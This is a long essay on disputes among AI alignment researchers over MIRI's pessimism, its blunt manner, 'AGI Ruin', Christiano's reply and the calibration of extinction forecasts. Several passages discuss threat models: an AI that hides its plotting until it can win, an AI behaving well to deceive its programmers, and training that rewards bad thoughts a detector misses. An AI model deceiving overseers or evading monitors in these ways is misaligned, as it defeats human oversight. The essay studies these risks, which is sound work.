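The draft introduced the case for catastrophe as Yudkowsky's "main argument". Yudkowsky asked people to stop using that phrase, because he had tailored these answers to Ngo's questions and would have answered others differently. Shah accepted this but wanted to know what the main argument was, if there was one. He asked whether this was one of several independent arguments, so that dropping it would change almost nothing, or whether refuting it would change Yudkowsky's mind a great deal. He said the answer would help him and his readers orient themselves. In the published Alignment Newsletter (2022), the sentence refers only to "his argument in this dialogue".

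Other corrections were about substance. Ngo had suggested that fairly limited AI systems might help by doing alignment research. Shah wrote that Yudkowsky found this plausible but unlikely, and Yudkowsky replied that it was "just not plausible". He thought any system that could do such research well enough to save the world would be dangerous because the work itself was so powerful, and that asking for a safe one was like asking for water that isn't wet. Shah pointed out that he had taken the word "plausible" from Yudkowsky, who had called the same idea one of the more plausible miracles. Yudkowsky gave much the same answer as in the September chat to the suggestion that an AI could state plans without carrying them out. He said that plans weak enough to be safe would be too weak to help.

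These emails help explain Shah's later complaint that Yudkowsky's position was hard to pin down. But Ngo also asked for changes to the summary, so some of the difficulty probably came from condensing a long chat.

Shah declared himself in "violent agreement" that consequentialist reasoning is a major danger and that people will build systems capable of it. He was more optimistic for three reasons:

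- Several imperfect methods might raise the level of intelligence at which AI becomes lethal. If an AI only states plans, for instance, a plan has to be complicated enough to fool the people carrying it out. Shah thought there was a real chance that such methods would hold until AI was powerful enough to end the danger.
- A consequentialist AI is a threat only if it has a bad goal, and developers might get a good enough one without much effort.
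- He expected some coordination to avoid the riskiest projects.

He wished Ngo and Yudkowsky had spent longer on whether limited AI could improve alignment research, which he considered a major point of disagreement.

Yudkowsky opened their live conversation by saying that people are optimistic because they describe their hopes so abstractly that the AI's properties can change as needed. In his example, an optimist pictures a helpful AI supplying complete recipes for nanotechnology when asked how powerful it would be, but giving a mathematician a hint when asked how safe it is. He said MIRI was the only one giving concrete examples, and called himself "one of the last living descendants" of a lineage that knew how to be concrete at all.

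This criticism was grandly phrased but useful, because it led Shah to work through a scheme in which AI systems debate in ordinary language. In the closing discussion, *Late 2021 MIRI Conversations* (2022), Shah explained that he had described a "stupidly inefficient" version of the scheme, rather than the one he actually expected, because Yudkowsky had wanted so much detail.

Talk of a "mainline", the one course of events that a person mostly expects, also puzzled Shah there. He thought in terms of probabilities spread over many possible futures and could not see why anyone would aim for a single one. Soares replied that people who combine separate hopeful properties can lose track of whether those properties are compatible. He compared them to someone who claims to imagine a number that is both even and odd, and said that showing 14 is even and 7 is odd does not support the claim. He asked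 Shah to describe one hopeful future to Yudkowsky in full detail. Another commenter explained why it helps to check assumptions against a worked example. Shah agreed that this was very useful, though he would not have called it a mainline prediction.

### Who changed their mind

The discussions gave Ngo and Shah a better understanding of what Yudkowsky believed, but neither seems to have adopted his estimate of the danger. Ngo and Christiano published further criticism of his case in 2022.

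In the closing discussion, Christiano wrote that he had joined in because he felt Yudkowsky was "overselling" his way of thinking about the future. He attributed most of the contrast between them to communication style and a smaller part to real differences in how they thought. He guessed that such disputes drag on because Yudkowsky believes in strong regularities that hold across nearly all possible futures, so a scenario that breaks one immediately looks wrong to him. To someone who does not see the regularity, the scenario is merely unlikely in its details, like every other specific scenario. If Christiano was right, asking each side to be more concrete would not settle much, because they would still disagree about whether the concrete story was believable.

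Christiano and Yudkowsky kept track of new evidence. Christiano expected AI to improve fairly smoothly, and Yudkowsky expected sudden jumps. In October Yudkowsky shared a result he called "an iota of evidence" for Christiano. He later brought up EfficientZero, a system that reportedly learned Atari games from only 100,000 frames of play. He thought this, if true, flatly contradicted Christiano's view of the most advanced AI, but he warned that he was having trouble finding how many frames the earlier system, MuZero, had needed.

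Tallinn got more out of Yudkowsky's answers than the others seem to have. Bensinger, Tallinn and Yudkowsky published a follow-up in which Tallinn asked how an AI in training might turn against its makers. Yudkowsky described an AI that at first plots openly because it has not realised that it should hide. It then conceals its intentions while its chances improve, and acts only when it would lose more than it gained by waiting longer. Tallinn accepted that once an AI had begun to hide and wait, the prophecy had "basically come true for practical purposes". He asked for more detail on the change from open plotting to concealment, which Yudkowsky gave at length. Yudkowsky was willing and able to supply the scenario Tallinn wanted, whereas Ngo had asked for the theory that made the scenarios likely.

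In the logs, two lab researchers heard Yudkowsky's views put bluntly, argued with them in detail and stayed unconvinced. The logs don't record how many other researchers his manner had already put off.

### Ngo's paper for machine-learning readers

Ngo (2021) set out his position in *Ngo's view on alignment difficulty* for the other participants, who commented on it line by line. He then wrote for a different audience, posting the first version of *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* in August 2022. Lawrence Chan and Sören Mindermann co-authored later versions.

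The paper starts from how companies train their most capable models, whereas Yudkowsky had started from what any powerful planner must be like. It argues that a general AI trained this way could learn to deceive people because deception earns higher reward. Such an AI could also develop its own goals that carry over to situations unlike its training, and then seek power to achieve them. The paper also reviews early experimental evidence for each step.

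These concerns overlap heavily with MIRI's, and the International Conference on Learning Representations, one of the main machine learning conferences, accepted the paper for 2024. Its reviewers were evidently willing to consider misaligned goals and power-seeking as a research topic. It is unclear whether they would have accepted MIRI's conclusion in equally polite language. Ngo and his co-authors changed the vocabulary and the evidence, but they also made a much weaker claim. They argued that misalignment could happen without substantial effort to prevent it, not that it was nearly certain.

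### Turner's conversation with Soares

Alex Turner, now a research scientist at Google DeepMind, gave the most direct testimony that MIRI's manner drove somebody away. In July 2022 he talked with Soares about alignment for an hour and a half. He wrote about the conversation in October 2023, in the comments on Kwa's account of working with Soares. LessWrong later moved that discussion to its own page, *Related Discussion from Thomas Kwa’s MIRI Research Experience*.

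Turner wrote that Soares had bulldozed him, and that this "killed my excitement for engaging with the MIRI-sphere" and dampened his enthusiasm for alignment theory. According to Turner's notes, Soares repeatedly said that he, Soares, had not yet ruled out some unflattering explanation for Turner's reasoning. Soares said he did this because politer statements were not getting his point across. Turner tried to cooperate in the first half of the conversation and mostly felt steamrolled. In the second half he treated the conversation as a contest and challenged claims he thought were shaky, and the exchange then felt fairly even to him.

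This was one bad conversation, and Turner did not blame MIRI's published writing or its estimate of the danger. He and Soares also disagreed about the research. Turner had been trying to explain shard theory, his approach to how trained systems acquire values, and over a year later he suspected that Soares still did not understand it. He might have kept to his own approach even after a pleasant conversation. But he said that punishing people for talking to you is a poor way to persuade them, and that he would be more open to Soares's views if Soares had behaved even somewhat reasonably.

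Soares accepted much of the description. He said an onlooker would have seen him frustrated, raising his voice and giving some mean replies. He had apologised after Turner complained in 2022 and had said he ought to warn people before discussing alignment with them. He then wrote a guide to communicating with him, which lists twelve ways such conversations go wrong, including condescension, dismissal and lashing out. He came to doubt that the guide helped, because nobody used the alternative ways of talking that it offered, and thought that lying on the floor in a funny hat seemed to work better.

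He did not accept that he had broken the community's norms. He argued that people now come from many conversational cultures, and that in these difficulties each side breaks rules the other considers basic. He thought he bore more of the responsibility because he was senior, so he offered apologies rather than criticisms. He said the trouble with Kwa's team had been despair, not anger. He believed academics usually avoid such trouble by deceiving themselves or others about how much hope they have for a piece of research, which he was unwilling to do.

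One commenter replied that academics often think a colleague's work is hopeless and say so, yet still leave the colleague feeling respected. Another defended Soares with an invented example. A researcher proposes an idea, and a critic finds a flaw that he says is one case of a general problem. The researcher fixes that flaw. The critic says the general problem remains, and that they could either repeat this for several more rounds or discuss the general problem now. The researcher feels dismissed, though the critic may be right. Anyone who thinks an entire approach is doomed will often be in the critic's position, which is roughly MIRI's position on most of the labs' alignment work. The second commenter thought the critic could have been more graceful, for example by explaining that he had already had many such conversations.

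Several readers wondered whether manner was the real issue. One argued that Soares communicates well when his ideas are sensible, and that people call him a bad communicator because he is wrong about important things. Another was bothered less by the hurt feelings than by the habit of stating surprising claims as if they were obvious and declining to elaborate, which Turner had attributed to Yudkowsky. This reader's concern was that even the best experts make mistakes and need to give reasons so that others can catch them. Ngo had a similar experience, though Yudkowsky had at least explained why he was declining. Jacob Steinhardt, who has managed many researchers, added that leaders get less useful feedback when people are afraid to cross them.

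Peter Barnett, who had been on Kwa's team, said Soares often assumed people were asking the stupidest version of a question and answered with a rant. Barnett admitted that many of the questions were confused, but he thought Soares could have given almost exactly the same feedback without making people feel bad. Barnett was still grateful and would probably join the project again. He believed MIRI had a way of seeing the alignment problem that almost nobody else shared and that was very hard to work out from its public writing.

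That is similar to what Yudkowsky had told Ngo, and it worried one reader, who noted that people who claim to have the only correct understanding of something have a poor record. The reader thought that if MIRI had a better way of framing the problem, publishing it would probably be harmless and would encourage others to take MIRI seriously. Someone else answered that the 2021 conversations were an attempt to publish such a framing, and that he had a fairly good grasp of MIRI's view after reading them and a later series. He blamed the remaining difficulty on communication, not secrecy.

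Three commenters had found Yudkowsky friendly in person. One had been warned many times about his arrogance, but had spoken to him briefly on five to ten occasions and found him neutral to friendly each time. Another had met him once, in a group discussion of alignment. Yudkowsky repeated points he had already made at length online, without condescension, and seemed to want everyone to understand. The third had brought him a project, and Yudkowsky quickly showed him that his optimism about it was misplaced. The commenter still remembered the meeting as jovial and looked back on it fondly.

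MIRI's new research manager, Lisa Thiergart, announced changes in response to the thread. Soares no longer managed anyone, and new research staff would report to her and would not have to deal with him. Anyone who wanted to work under him would first see the communication guide and reports like Turner's, and would start with a trial period. MIRI would also draft a communications policy for all its staff, including Soares.

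These measures protected MIRI's employees. They did not cover Turner, who had never been one, or a lab researcher who starts talking to Soares at a conference. Soares said in the thread that he gave no warning to people who merely asked his opinion of something on a whiteboard as he walked past, and that he was not convinced he needed to.

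## "AGI Ruin" and its critics, 2022

Few lab researchers argued with Soares for an hour and a half, as Turner did. They were more likely to encounter MIRI's manner in print, and two posts that Yudkowsky published in 2022 did much to establish its reputation. He wrote that humanity was almost certainly going to die and that nearly everyone working to prevent this was achieving nothing. A LessWrong commenter later said that MIRI had been much more willing to play along with the AI companies before that year, and that it criticised them openly afterwards.

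### "Death with Dignity"

Yudkowsky posted "MIRI announces new 'Death With Dignity' strategy" on LessWrong on 1 April. He had already talked of dying with dignity in the September 2021 chat. Jeffrey Ladish, who replied in *Don't die with dignity; instead play to your outs*, took him to be arguing that humanity is very likely doomed because alignment is so hard and workable strategies so lacking, that the right response is to maximise the log odds of survival, and that the way to do that is to think in terms of dying with dignity.

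The odds of survival are the chance of surviving divided by the chance of not surviving, and the log odds are the logarithm of that ratio. On this scale, raising humanity's chances from 1% to 2% is worth about as much as raising them from 50% to 67%, because each change roughly doubles the odds. A researcher who expects to fail therefore still has something to work for, and doesn't have to become optimistic first.

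The date confused people. A colleague at MIRI explained, in a comment that Yudkowsky and Soares endorsed, that only the title and the answer to the sixth question were jokes. In that answer, Yudkowsky half-pretended that the rest of the post was a joke, but it was his honest opinion. MIRI had not given up on reducing the risk, and it did not require its researchers to share his estimate. The colleague had surveyed them a year earlier, and the five who replied put the danger at between 66% and 98%. Readers had some reason to be annoyed that they had to work out which parts of such a message were serious.

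Ladish was willing to accept the first two claims but disliked the third. He found the framing "demotivating and depressing" and did not expect it to help him improve anyone's odds, though he acknowledged that other people's minds might work differently. Another reader said the post had made them cry and asked whether MIRI could offer guidance on coping.

Others had the older complaint that they did not know what to work on. One commenter said some people felt "hung out to dry", because Yudkowsky seemed to expect most approaches to fail and had not said what followed from that. The MIRI colleague suggested trying new approaches to alignment, making models easier to understand, resolving the field's major disagreements, and building teams that could run machine-learning experiments well. A lab researcher could have done several of these at work, but few would have found the suggestions, which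 were in a reply to a comment.

### The list of lethalities

On 5 June Yudkowsky published *AGI Ruin: A List of Lethalities*. He wrote that he had failed several times to produce a well-organised version. People had different reasons for thinking that humanity would survive, he said, and some were loudly upset if he did not address theirs first. He gave up and published "a poorly organized list of individual rants" because the alternative was to publish nothing.

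The list has 43 points, most of them technical. Its central argument is that the first developers to run a dangerously capable AI must get its alignment right on the first try, because a failure would kill everyone. Keeping their own AI weak would not save them because, as Yudkowsky had argued in the September chat, somebody else would soon build a stronger one. He concluded that they would need to use their AI for a "pivotal act", something drastic enough to stop anyone else from building a lethal one. His example was destroying all the world's GPUs, the chips that AI runs on. He said he did not advocate this and was only indicating how much power such an act would take. An AI that powerful would be dangerous to operate, and its developers would have to rely on alignment training done under much safer conditions.

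Yudkowsky said he would accept a powerful AI that carried out its task with less than a 50% chance of killing more than a billion people. He also thought alignment was possible in principle. He believed people could probably build an aligned superintelligence in six months if they had a textbook from a hundred years in the future with all the simple methods that really work, but he did not expect them to find those methods in time.

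In the last seven points, Yudkowsky wrote that the AI safety field did not appear to be "remotely productive" on its lethal problems. He repeated his charge that almost everyone in it chose problems to get a publishable paper. He argued that giving the field a billion dollars would produce mostly noise. He also wrote that hiring proven geniuses from other disciplines would not help much, because they probably could not tell good alignment work from bad. He said funders could not tell either without him "standing over their shoulders".

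Yudkowsky wrote in "AGI Ruin" that he had noticed the dangers without prompting, and that he found it hard to feel hopeful about researchers who had waited for somebody to persuade them. This was an odd thing to say in a persuasive document, because it applied to any researcher the document convinced. He added that reading the list could not make someone a core alignment researcher, because that required the ability to write it unprompted, and apparently nobody else had done so.

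Yudkowsky asked his readers to look for the flaws in their own plans, instead of proposing solutions and leaving other people to refute them. He also wanted them to become the "cynical old veteran" of the field right away, before they learned from experience how hard the problem was. He admitted that some of his analysis was bound to be mistaken. The closing points read as exhausted as well as contemptuous. He said he had tried very hard to replace himself before his health got worse, and that a world likely to survive would not leave this job to "one tired guy with health problems". A sympathetic lab researcher could learn a good deal from the technical points, but would still finish the list without a project to work on.

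Some admirers of the list wanted it rewritten. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *On AGI Ruin* (2022), thought its core message mattered most and called for another writer to produce an organised version "without the ranting". One reader wrote *Summary of "AGI Ruin"* because he wanted a shorter, tidier version. *The basic reasons I expect AGI ruin* (April 2023) listed ten simpler points. Its author had been using the original to explain his worries, but found it rather long and too focused on particular technical problems.

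### Christiano's reply

Christiano answered on 19 June with *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer*, which lists 19 agreements and 27 disagreements. He stated most of the disagreements without arguing for them and said he was copying Yudkowsky's rambling style.

Christiano agreed with Yudkowsky on substantial points. He thought there was a good chance that powerful AI systems would deliberately and permanently disempower humanity, possibly in an abrupt coup, and that people might not agree about the danger until it had already arrived. He also agreed that many alignment projects make no progress on the key difficulties, because researchers drift towards whatever is most tractable. Yudkowsky had made a similar criticism of the field, but Christiano worded his in a way that few researchers would take personally.

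Christiano's main criticism was that Yudkowsky "makes confident assertions that are much stronger than anything suggested by actual argument". In the comments he put the chance of humanity losing control of its future to AI at about 20%, rather than 99.99%, and the chance of extinction a little lower. One reader, who would have guessed anywhere from 30% to 90%, was relieved. But 20% is still an enormous risk, and Christiano said he had begun with the points on which he agreed with Yudkowsky partly so that nobody would think he was saying everything was fine.

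Interpretability shows what the disagreement was about. Yudkowsky had raised three objections to relying on it:

- Researchers have no idea what is going on inside large networks. Graphs of where a network directs its attention do not tell them whether it is planning to kill them.
- If they did catch a moderately capable system planning this, they could refuse to run it. But they still would not know how to build a stronger system that had no such plan, and a less careful company would destroy the world two years later.
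- Training a system until a detector of bad thoughts goes quiet partly rewards better thoughts and partly rewards bad thoughts that the detector misses.

Christiano agreed that interpretability was hard and that many people were unreasonably optimistic about it. He said he might have sympathised if Yudkowsky had held his view with moderate confidence. But Yudkowsky was highly confident while, in Christiano's opinion, "mostly ignorant about the current state of the field". Christiano also argued that an objection to one way of using interpretability, such as training against a detector, counts only against that way. Anyone who predicts that the whole line of research will fail has to argue that no version will work, including versions people think of after years of further study.

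If a lab uses its detector only to test finished systems, not to train them, Yudkowsky's third objection no longer applies directly. His second still does, because the lab might learn that its system is dangerous without learning how to fix it. The lab could then try other training methods and see which produce systems that pass, though choosing methods this way is a weak form of training against the detector. It could also show the result to a government. Yudkowsky had given good reasons to doubt that interpretability would be enough, but he had not shown that all these uses together would make almost no difference, as near-certainty requires.

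Christiano and Yudkowsky also disagreed about how much people can learn before what Yudkowsky calls the first critical try, the first time somebody runs an AI capable of killing everyone if it is misaligned. Christiano accepted that developers have to get alignment right on that try. He complained that Yudkowsky often slid from this to the claim that people can learn nothing about alignment from earlier experiments and failures. Christiano expected to learn a lot from them. For example, researchers already had toy models of alignment failures and standards for interpretability that they could not yet meet. He worried that companies could build valuable products without doing this work, so nothing would force them to do it. He thought this made the problem vastly harder for institutions but not so much harder for scientists.

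The complaint is a little unfair to *AGI Ruin*, where Yudkowsky says that people can gather "all sorts of information" from weaker systems, but argues that much of it will not help. His example is an AI that behaves well to deceive its programmers. If that problem appears at about the average time, around half of all alignment problems will appear only after it. Researchers could try to provoke the later problems early, but they would have to foresee every dangerous one, reproduce it in the right form, and find a solution that still worked on a far more capable system.

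Christiano replied that researchers can study deception in advance too. If they fail to solve it, everyone dies and the later problems don't matter. If they solve it, they can then study those problems. He therefore thought the order in which problems appear had little effect on the overall chance of success.

This works only if researchers have time to study the later problems before they become lethal. Yudkowsky expected AI to improve so fast that many problems would arrive at once, and he thought some would first appear in a system already able to defeat its creators. Christiano expected developers to keep training AI as its intelligence gradually increased. Much of this dispute therefore stems from their 2021 disagreement about whether progress would be smooth or sudden. A commenter suggested a middle position, that thorough experimentation prevents the really embarrassing failures but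 a fatal surprise can still come later.

Yudkowsky supported his pessimism by pointing out that MIRI had tried and failed to solve the shutdown problem. Christiano replied that this failure showed little about how hard the problem was, because society had put very little effort into alignment so far and MIRI would probably fail at most of the problems that established research fields routinely solve.

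He also called Yudkowsky's reasoning about how training carries over to new situations "pretty sloppy", and said the list mostly gathered up old points and ranted about them. But he was criticizing one person's arguments and said which ones, while Yudkowsky had dismissed most of a field without naming the papers. Shimi had objected to the same thing the previous autumn.

Christiano and Yudkowsky also discussed whether anyone else could have written such a list. Christiano pointed to a report by his organisation, the Alignment Research Center, on getting an AI to tell people what it knows. He said it described at least ten difficulties as serious as the roughly twenty technical ones in *AGI Ruin*, and that about half were the same. Yudkowsky skimmed it and could not find the difficulties collected in one place. He thought researchers should do this and admitted that he had not done it enough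 himself. Christiano referred him to a long footnote where he had now written out ten. He explained that the report concerned one central problem and raised each difficulty when a possible solution ran into it. So Yudkowsky may have been right that nobody else had made a list, but that was weak evidence that nobody else had noticed the problems.

### Whether MIRI made engagement hard

Christiano also wrote that people with Yudkowsky's views had not engaged very productively with those who disagreed and had "often made such engagement hard". He said anyone who pressed one of the key points would soon reach details that Yudkowsky could not easily defend to a smart, disinterested audience. He doubted that Yudkowsky could pass an ideological Turing test, which means describing your opponents' position so well that people cannot tell you from someone who holds it.

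Christiano, who had argued with Yudkowsky at length, complained that Yudkowsky's arguments were mostly not public in a form that people could examine, and that he relied on intuitions he believed experience had confirmed. Christiano said that if experience had confirmed them, they should help Yudkowsky predict things better than other people could, and he offered to make competing predictions on any question Yudkowsky liked. He did not mention rudeness here, and a politer version of *AGI Ruin* would not have addressed his complaint.

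A comment under the reply, apparently by Ngo, who had joined OpenAI by then, went further. Its author recalled Yudkowsky often saying in their debate that his ideas were hard to explain, and argued that someone who understood them well enough to be so confident would have found it easier. Another commenter objected that experts can have sound intuitions they cannot put into words. Outsiders are right to want an explanation, the commenter argued, but an expert's confidence should depend on whether he is correct, not on how well he persuades people. Ngo conceded that this was a judgement call, but said he thought less of the intuitions because Yudkowsky seemed confused that Ngo cared about predictions made in advance. He still thought them interesting and valuable, and wanted people who shared them to work them out in detail, for instance with toy models.

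Researchers inside a lab also answered the list at length. On 12 August, members of DeepMind's alignment team published *DeepMind alignment team opinions on AGI ruin arguments*. Eight of them had gone through *AGI Ruin* section by section, recorded how far they agreed with each argument and added comments, without putting names to the opinions. They wanted to learn which arguments worried them most and what these implied for their own work. They disagreed with the idea of a pivotal act mainly because most of them thought it unlikely that a small group would need to take one drastic action to save the world, though they also had ethical objections to planning for it.

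The team kept publishing after that. Victoria Krakovna, who posts as Vika, gathered its posts that November in *DeepMind Alignment Team on Threat Models and Plans* (Vika, 2022). One examines a central claim of *AGI Ruin*, that an AI's capabilities will generalise further than its alignment, and another reviews the literature on how AI might cause a catastrophe. This counts as engagement, and it came after the most abrasive thing MIRI's leaders had yet published about the field.

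### "Why privately?!"

In a comment on Christiano's reply, one reader said he had privately written his own list of disagreements when *AGI Ruin* came out, and was happy to find that much of it matched Christiano's. He too thought Yudkowsky treated "this approach does not obviously work" as if it meant "this approach is doomed". He also rejected the idea that people were unlikely to make progress on alignment unless they had discovered the problem themselves, and pointed out that nobody expects this of people who work on climate change.

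Yudkowsky asked, "Why privately?!" He wondered whether people had been afraid of how others would receive their disagreement until Christiano went first. He said this happens in many fields, and that it explained why the tone of AI safety discussions had changed so quickly once he "came right out and was first to say everybody's dead". If the same fear was now holding back people who disagreed with him, he wanted them to speak up, especially if they thought they had solutions.

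Yudkowsky gave no evidence for his account of the change in tone, but it is plausible and a serious argument for blunt speech. A pessimist who expects ridicule may stay quiet until someone more prominent says the same thing. But the same reasoning is an equally strong argument against blunt speech, because a prominent person who states a view forcefully also makes it harder for others to contradict.

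Early the next morning, a pseudonymous commenter told Yudkowsky that he did not see how his position as a community leader affected people. The commenter argued that when Yudkowsky wrote a long, angry post saying that others' efforts were useless and that he was tired of criticising their plans, people stopped proposing plans. Whatever he had meant, most readers would, in the commenter's view, conclude that "they should just shut up because they're not you". The commenter made an exception for well-known figures like Christiano. The comment reached 205 points.

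Yudkowsky found this hard to reconcile with someone writing out a list of disagreements with him. He worried that anyone who wrote such a list but kept it private must be expecting hostility from other people too. A self-described layperson replied that this happened when a community leader was condescending to people who asked questions. This reader had questions and criticisms but would never post them on LessWrong, because even if Yudkowsky did not answer with a put-down, someone who had learned from his example would. The reader thought the site had become noticeably more hostile since "Death with Dignity".

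That is direct testimony of silence, and the reason given was manner rather than pessimism. Another commenter likewise objected to Yudkowsky's recent posts because they insulted the reader, not because they were gloomy. But others had ordinary reasons for keeping quiet. One had read the list and disagreed with much of it, but did not expect a written reply to be particularly useful because he thought Yudkowsky's whole picture of how values arise was mistaken. Another often wrote down thoughts about alignment but did not publish them because he was still learning. He guessed that reasons like this mattered more than fear of high-status people, and he thought LessWrong was good at showing that it valued criticism.

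The votes partly support him. Christiano's reply reached 889 points, the highest score among the well over a hundred posts that LessWrong lists as linking to *AGI Ruin*. But Christiano was already one of the most respected people in the field. One commenter claimed that people who disagreed with Yudkowsky or other famous users had to meet a much higher standard to get a hearing than people who agreed with them.

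Some readers liked Yudkowsky's manner. One said he would take his own plans to Yudkowsky first, because Yudkowsky was so obviously not trying to look professional that his judgements were easier to trust. Another thought the urgent tone could cause panic and despair but also alerted people, and guessed that it did more good than harm. Christiano was unsure whether it did and could see both sides. Another reader had skimmed *AGI Ruin* but read Christiano's reply from start to finish in one sitting.

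Turner seems to have been in the thread, since one commenter mentioned his own unpublished document on shard theory. The commenter said *AGI Ruin* had made him think alignment was less difficult, because he had expected a gloomy post from Yudkowsky and was relieved to find no obstacle he had not already considered. He was holding his document back because most readers misunderstood it and gave up before they reached the main ideas. If the commenter was Turner, the harshest of MIRI's public writing left him willing to argue, and his private conversation with Soares about a month later put him off.

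None of the people who described being silenced said they worked at an AI lab. Lab researchers may have felt the same and had less reason to say so in public. Those on DeepMind's team had colleagues to discuss the list with before they published anything. Newcomers with an idea and nobody to discuss it with were probably the most exposed to Yudkowsky's judgement. One reader responded to the argument by opening a thread for half-baked AI safety ideas, where newcomers could post without being sure they were right.

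## Whether near-certainty of extinction can be calibrated

Christiano accused Yudkowsky of being far more confident than his arguments allowed. MIRI usually answers such charges by saying that it reports what its leaders really believe, but sincere forecasters can still give numbers that are much too high. MIRI's alarm can justify its bluntness only if the alarm is roughly accurate, and it is not obvious how anyone could check that.

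### The stated figures

Yudkowsky has rarely given numerical probabilities. In 2021 he put the chance that a miracle would save humanity at "below 10%", but only after Ngo pressed him. In 2022 he wrote of near-certain death.

Soares has been more forthcoming. In *Comments on Carlsmith's “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”* (2021), he estimated the chance of an AI catastrophe by 2070 in two ways and got 77% and 69%, both of which he thought were too low. He said most of the remaining hope came from the possibility that AI would arrive later than he expected, and he would have given humanity much better odds if it arrived after 2070. In 2022, after "AGI Ruin" came out, he put the chance of ruin from misaligned AI, excluding deliberate misuse, at more than 90% within the lifetimes of people now alive.

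Estimates from others at MIRI vary. The five researchers who answered the internal survey gave figures from 66% to 98%. Bensinger wrote in 2023 that extreme disaster was very likely but gave no percentage. The institute's own estimate of "upward of 90%" applies only if governments do not respond aggressively.

These figures do not all describe the same event, and a forecast can't be scored without knowing which event it is about. The 2070 estimates are for humanity permanently losing power to AI, while MIRI usually talks about everyone dying. In the comments on MIRI's 2024 communications plan, one critic argued that an AI takeover would probably leave some people alive, because the AI, or some other party it bargained with, might care enough to spend a tiny fraction of its resources on them. He put the chance that a takeover kills literally everyone at under 50%. If he is right, the chance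 of extinction is below 50% even if a takeover is certain. A member of MIRI's staff replied that the institute would not talk of AI killing everyone if it thought survivors were likely. The main exception the staff member considered was an AI that stored scans of human brains, and he gave about a 50% chance that it would not keep any.

### Scoring a forecast of extinction

Forecasters often score themselves with the logarithmic rule. The score is the natural logarithm of the probability the forecaster gave to what happened, so a perfect forecast scores zero and all others score less. Under this rule, people get the best score on average by stating what they believe.

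Suppose one forecaster says an event is 60% likely and another says 99%. If it happens, the second forecaster scores better by ln(0.99/0.60), or about 0.50. If it does not, the second scores worse by ln(0.40/0.01), or about 3.69. Saying 99% therefore gives a better average score only if the true chance is above 3.69/(0.50 + 3.69), or about 88%.

Most of that risk comes from the last few percentage points. Saying 90% instead of 60% adds 0.41 to the score if extinction happens and subtracts 1.39 if it doesn't, so it improves the expected score only if the true chance is above 77%. Moving from 90% to 99% adds only 0.10 or subtracts 2.30, so the true chance must be above 96%. "Upward of 90%" and "almost certainly" may sound alike to a frightened reader, but the second needs much better evidence.

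People alive in 2071 could score Soares's estimate for 2070 as a miss, but if extinction had happened, there would probably be no one left to score it as correct. MIRI's figure is conditional on governments not stepping in, so it couldn't be scored if they did. A single forecast is also weak evidence of calibration. MIRI's calibration therefore has to be judged by its earlier predictions and by how it arrived at its number.

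### Carlsmith's six steps

Joe Carlsmith's *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2021) is the best-known public attempt to work out such a number. Carlsmith was then a researcher at Open Philanthropy, and he left for Anthropic in November 2025 to help design the character of its Claude models. The report considers AI systems that outperform the best humans at powerful tasks such as science or persuasion, make and carry out plans, and understand what gaining power over people would let them do. It splits the danger from these systems into six steps and gives each a probability, assuming the earlier ones have happened. Soares later gave his own off-the-cuff probabilities for the same steps.

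| Step, by 2070 | Carlsmith | Soares |
|---|---|---|
| Building such systems is possible and affordable | 65% | 85% |
| There are strong incentives to build them | 80% | 100% |
| Safe versions are much harder to build than dangerous ones that still look attractive to use | 40% | 90% |
| Some systems in use seek power and do over $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 95% |
| This grows until nearly all of humanity has permanently lost power | 40% | 95% |
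| That loss destroys humanity's long-term potential | 95% | 100% |
| All six | about 5% | about 69% |

The third and fifth steps account for most of the gap. Using Soares's figures for those two steps alone would raise Carlsmith's answer from 5% to about 27%. On the third step, Carlsmith was unsure how often a dangerous system would look safe enough to deploy, because he expected testing to expose many problems and companies to watch for deception. On the fifth, he thought people might contain a system even after it had done enormous damage. Soares thought an AI that could do a trillion dollars' worth of harm could very likely kill everyone, and that AI might go from the first ability to the second in a weekend.

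They also disagreed about how people would react to a disaster short of extinction. Soares pointed to the coronavirus, which he called a ten-trillion-dollar warning about pandemics, and predicted that the world would still not ban research that makes viruses more dangerous. Carlsmith found this fairly compelling but pointed to Chernobyl and Three Mile Island, after which some countries turned away from nuclear power. He thought that a rogue AI that killed 50 million people would lead to research bans and perhaps threats of war. Soares agreed that it might, but thought it unlikely that an AI could kill 50 million people without being able to kill everyone else.

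Carlsmith did not put much trust in his 5%. With low and high guesses for each step, his estimate ranged from about 1% to about 40%, and his central estimate moved between 1% and 10% depending on his mood. In May 2022 he added a note raising the total to more than 10%. The original 5% accounts for the chance that nobody builds such systems by 2070. If somebody does, his original steps imply a risk of about 8%, which is the better figure to compare with MIRI's, though still far below it.

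He also had two general doubts. The story felt to him like one very specific way things could go, and he thought such visions of the future are usually wrong. And he noted that the friends and colleagues he discussed it with were already worried about AI, which might have distorted his judgement. Both doubts apply at least as strongly to people who work at MIRI.

### Soares's objection to the steps

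Soares agreed with Carlsmith that the risk was at least 5% and called his report "clear, extensive, and well-reasoned", but objected that its method was biased towards low answers. Someone who wants to seem reasonable hesitates to assign 97% to any step and tends to stay closer to the middle. If each step is given 50%, three steps yield a one in eight chance and six yield one in 64, whatever the subject. Carlsmith's 5% lay between those results, and Soares worried that it came mostly from the number of steps.

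Yudkowsky calls this the multiple-stage fallacy. In the standard example, the forecaster Nate Silver split Donald Trump's path to the 2016 Republican nomination into stages and concluded that Trump had very little chance. Trump got through the early stages because he was a better campaigner than Silver had assumed, which also made him more likely to get through the later ones.

Multiplying the steps is correct if each probability takes the earlier steps into account. The mistake is to estimate the fifth step using only what we know today. If Carlsmith's first four steps had come true, AI systems would already be seeking power and doing immense damage, and people would know a lot more about how well they were coping. Soares therefore thought the later probabilities should become extreme. He also wanted Carlsmith to give more weight to catastrophes that did not pass through all six steps, such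 as someone accidentally deploying a dangerous system.

Carlsmith answered that some claims do depend on many separate things. A prediction that you will win the lottery and then be struck by lightning while a shark eats you deserves a very low probability, and nobody should raise it by refusing to count the parts. He thought the skill was in splitting an argument where it naturally divides, and he considered three steps close to the minimum for this one: AI arrives, alignment is a real problem, and people fail to solve it and die. He was willing to consider a stronger link between his fourth and fifth steps, but he could see no reason why the difficulty of alignment should depend on when AI arrives or on how well governments respond, and the best common factor he could suggest was that "Eliezer is right about stuff".

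Carlsmith had also tried a version with only three steps, at 65%, 35% and 20%, which again gave about 5%. But he had deliberately kept the versions consistent with one another, so their agreement was not an independent check that could answer Soares's criticism.

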